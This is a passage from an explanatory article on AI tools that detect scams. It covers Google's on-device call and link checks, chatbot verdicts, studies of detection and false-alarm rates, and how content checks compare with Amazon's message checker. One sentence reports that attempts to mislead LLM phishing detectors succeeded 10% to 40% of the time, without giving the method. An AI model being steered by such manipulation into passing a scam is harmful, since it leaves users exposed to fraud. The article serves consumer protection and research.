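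On supported phones, a smaller version of Gemini also uses live information from the web to assess unfamiliar links before the user taps them. This could help identify a fake login page that is too new to be on any list of known scams, like the week-old one that Which? found.

Google has a separate tool for phone calls, which is off by default. It analyses the conversation on the phone itself and doesn't store the audio or a transcript. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to let everyone know that the tool is on. If a scam seems likely, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". That help page says the tool is only available on Google's Pixel phones, but Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says it is also available on the Samsung Galaxy S26 in the US.

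Google's example is a caller who demands gift cards to complete a delivery. The tool might also react to a fake Amazon employee who asks for a one-time passcode, although Google doesn't mention that case. Amazon's checker would correctly confirm that Amazon sent the passcode, but a tool that follows the call can judge what the caller asks the customer to do with it.

Google warns that the call tool is "not 100% accurate", but doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It says Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocks or flags, presumably including false alarms, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

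### Asking a chatbot

People can also paste a suspicious message into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask whether it is a scam. The chatbot usually gives a verdict with reasons. The message goes to the chatbot company's servers, so people should leave out card numbers and passcodes.

The chatbot can judge only what the user gives it and what it can look up. Someone who copies the visible words of an email leaves out the web address behind each button, which was one of the best clues in the Facebook example. Like Amazon's checker, a chatbot also helps only people who already doubt a message.

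The wording of the prompt can also affect the answer. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tried several prompts on nine models. Better prompts raised the score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 50% to 57%, but the same strategy could make OpenAI's larger o1 model less accurate.

One of their prompts listed twelve common signs of a scam, including unsolicited contact, urgency and an official look. Amazon's genuine alert to Renee Stevens, sent after an intruder used her account to order a laptop, would probably have shown all three.

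### How often the models are wrong

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) imitated an ordinary person asking a chatbot for help. They collected 175,430 scam conversations that Reddit users posted between June 2020 and December 2025, and asked four models, "Does this text look like a scam or not?" They also tested the models on more than 230,000 harmless conversations.

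Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams, and OpenAI's service returned no verdict on about another 3.5%. Newer models may do better.

The models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which open with a friendly message that seems meant for somebody else. They did much better on fake parcel and toll notices, which tend to follow a template. Many fake Amazon messages also follow a template, so GPT-5's miss rate for them may be lower than its overall rate.

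However, the 0.5% false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic, because the harmless messages in the test were casual conversations, not delivery notices or security alerts. A model that called every parcel notice a scam would have caught all the fake ones without raising any false alarms. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often LLaMA 3.3 would reject a real delivery text from Amazon.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares three models on emails in four languages. The table shows how many English phishing emails each model missed and how many legitimate emails it wrongly flagged in each language.

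| Model | Missed phishing, English | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla | False alarms, Chinese | False alarms, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.1% | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Grok-3 caught all the English phishing but also flagged almost a quarter of the legitimate emails. The miss rates are unreliable because all the percentages are consistent with a test set of just nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. If the test was that small, the difference between a miss rate of 11.1% and zero is a single email.

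The false-alarm rates are based on more emails and differ widely between languages. Claude Sonnet 4 raised about 13 times as many false alarms in Bangla as in English. A check against Amazon's log should be less sensitive to language, because the log either contains a message or doesn't, but the assistant still has to understand the customer's description.

False alarm rates also varied widely between models in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026). Of 1,426 harmless messages, GPT-4o flagged 38 (2.7%) as scams and Gemini 2.0 flagged 351 (25%). Two smaller models that the researchers had trained on scam data flagged four each.

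Special training doesn't guarantee such good results. The worst model in the test by Lu and colleagues was Mistral Fraud, which its developers had trained on invented transcripts specifically to detect fraud. It wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations. A model trained on one collection of scams may also do poorly on another, as Topcuoglu and colleagues found with BERT, an older type of language model.

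A tool can also look up the links in a message, but this often finds nothing. Lu and colleagues checked 31,288 links from scam messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus programs. VirusTotal had never analysed 71% of them. Only about 10% of all the links had been flagged as malicious by at least one program. Some of the sites may have been offline or harmless by then, but the lack of a warning about a link doesn't prove that the message is safe.

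### Messages that nobody can judge from the text

Topcuoglu and colleagues gave their models a third answer, "uncertain". Human annotators had used this label for messages that even experts couldn't classify without outside information, such as the sender's email address or details about a link. They applied it to 802 of the 2,742 messages, or 29%. In a collection of 59,991 messages from a security company, the share was 33%.

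The best models chose the right label about 65% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other studies' detection rates, because the models chose between three labels instead of two. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But even a much better model can't recover information that the message doesn't contain.

The researchers' attempt to collect legitimate messages shows how hard it can be to judge a message by its content. They recruited people online to submit screenshots of legitimate messages and received 857. The annotators labelled only 376 of them "clean", 279 "scam" and 202 "uncertain". Some people may have ignored the instructions or believed that a scam was genuine, or the annotators may have mistaken genuine messages for scams. Checking the supposed senders' records could have settled many of these cases.

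Sometimes the missing evidence is on the website a text links to. *FraudSMSWalker* (2026) introduces a test with 699 cases, each pairing the claim in a text with the content of the linked page. A text about a delayed parcel may be harmless if the page only shows tracking information, but not if it asks for card details. Customers shouldn't open the link to find out, so a tool that can inspect the page safely has an advantage over a chatbot that sees only the text.

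### Are scams written by AI harder to detect?

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compares the vocabulary of legitimate emails, older phishing emails and phishing emails written by AI. The AI-written ones had more in common with the legitimate emails. The researchers conclude that the AI-written emails are more likely to escape detection. This is plausible, but similar vocabulary doesn't show that a particular detector would miss them.

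*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which traditional filters became much less accurate after AI reworded the messages. In the paper's own tests, two language models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B, detected phishing well, but their performance depended on whether they were also given the emails' metadata (information such as the sender, as distinct from the text). This makes sense, because a scammer can polish the text of a fake Amazon email without controlling an Amazon web address.

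There is also some evidence that older methods can detect AI-written phishing emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a conventional detector worked well on phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, but the test used only 88 emails. The researchers had generated about 300 and rejected the rest, many because they weren't convincing. They attributed this to the models' safeguards, and criminals may use models with weaker ones.

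AI-written scams therefore seem harder to catch for filters that rely on wording, but it is less clear how much harder they are for current language models. Scammers may also try to mislead the model. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* tested such attempts and found that 10% to 40% succeeded.

### Do warnings change what people do?

An accurate warning is useful only if people act on it. Google describes a customer, Majik B., who got a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address and mentioned a suspicious charge. Majik works in IT and is usually careful, but he stayed on the line until his phone warned him of a possible scam. He then hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. The story shows how a warning can work, but Google chose it for publicity and is unlikely to publicize cases in which people ignored a warning.

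Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested a more elaborate system, which uses a language model to predict what a scammer would write next and shows the prediction only to the potential victim. If the stranger's next message closely resembles the prediction, the person has reason to be suspicious. The system also gives a score for how likely the conversation is to be a scam, with an explanation.

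In surveys and interactive experiments, this help made people better at recognising scams, particularly fake jobs. But the people most at risk were often the least receptive to it. The study measured whether people recognised scams, not whether they would refuse to pay a persuasive caller.

Explanations may influence people less than their designers hope. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which isn't about scams, found that people often didn't consider an AI's explanation in detail, especially when they already agreed with its suggestion. Participants gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and those who took longer to form one were less likely to change it. People without prior knowledge of AI were easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

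If the same is true of scams, a chatbot that wrongly calls a message harmless could lead a customer to drop a correct suspicion. Customers would be sensible to decide what worries them about a message before they ask any AI about it, including Amazon's checker, so that they can see whether the answer deals with that worry.

### One message, two checks

Suppose a customer receives a well-written fake Prime renewal email that uses their name and has a button to cancel the membership. A content check may find nothing wrong with the wording, so the result depends largely on the sender's address and the link behind the button. If the customer pastes only the text into a chatbot, the chatbot may not flag the email as a scam.

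Amazon's checker should find no match for this email, unless it wrongly matches the email to a real renewal notice that Amazon sent around the same time.

If a customer gets a fake text claiming to be from a parcel carrier, with a link to pay a small redelivery fee, Amazon's checker can only confirm that Amazon didn't send it. A content check is more useful because it can assess the fee, link and unfamiliar number together, and because models are good at recognising this type of scam. But some carriers charge genuine fees, so the customer should look up the parcel on the carrier's website before paying.

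| Message | Content check | Amazon's checker | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written fake Prime renewal email | May miss it | Should find no match | Amazon's checker |
| Fake text from a parcel carrier | Will probably flag it | Can say only that Amazon didn't send it | Content check, then the carrier's website |
| Genuine Amazon security alert | May wrongly flag it | Should confirm it if the description is precise | Amazon's checker |
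| Genuine Amazon passcode, followed by a fake caller | May warn about the caller's request | Confirms the passcode, but should find no match for the call | Content check of the call |
| "Wrong number" message from a stranger | Often misses it | Not designed for it | Neither |

The two approaches complement each other because they tend to fail for different reasons. A content check misses a fake that looks genuine, while Amazon's checker is more likely to go wrong when the customer describes a message badly. If a content check missed one fake in five and Amazon's checker wrongly confirmed one in a hundred, about one fake in 500 would get past both, assuming the errors were independent. The errors may overlap, though, since a close copy of an email that Amazon sent the same day could get past both.

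Using both checks can also make customers distrust more genuine messages. In a hypothetical case where the content check wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages and Amazon's checker wrongly rejects 3%, a customer who distrusts every message that fails either check will distrust about 8% of genuine ones. Customers therefore need a way to decide between conflicting answers.

For a message in Amazon's name, customers should usually give Amazon's answer more weight than another tool's. If a chatbot finds nothing wrong with the renewal email but Amazon has no record of it, the customer should ignore the email and check the membership in the app. If a chatbot calls a security alert a scam but Amazon confirms it, with the right time and source, the customer should open the app and handle the problem there. But if a phone warns that a caller seems to be a scammer, the customer should hang up, even if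 Amazon has confirmed the text that the caller is asking about.

Phones may eventually run both kinds of check automatically. Pogorelec reports that Google is working with several banks on "verified financial calls". When a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank placed it. If not, Android ends the call and tells the customer. This is a record check like Monzo's, but the customer doesn't have to know about it or open an app while a scammer is talking.
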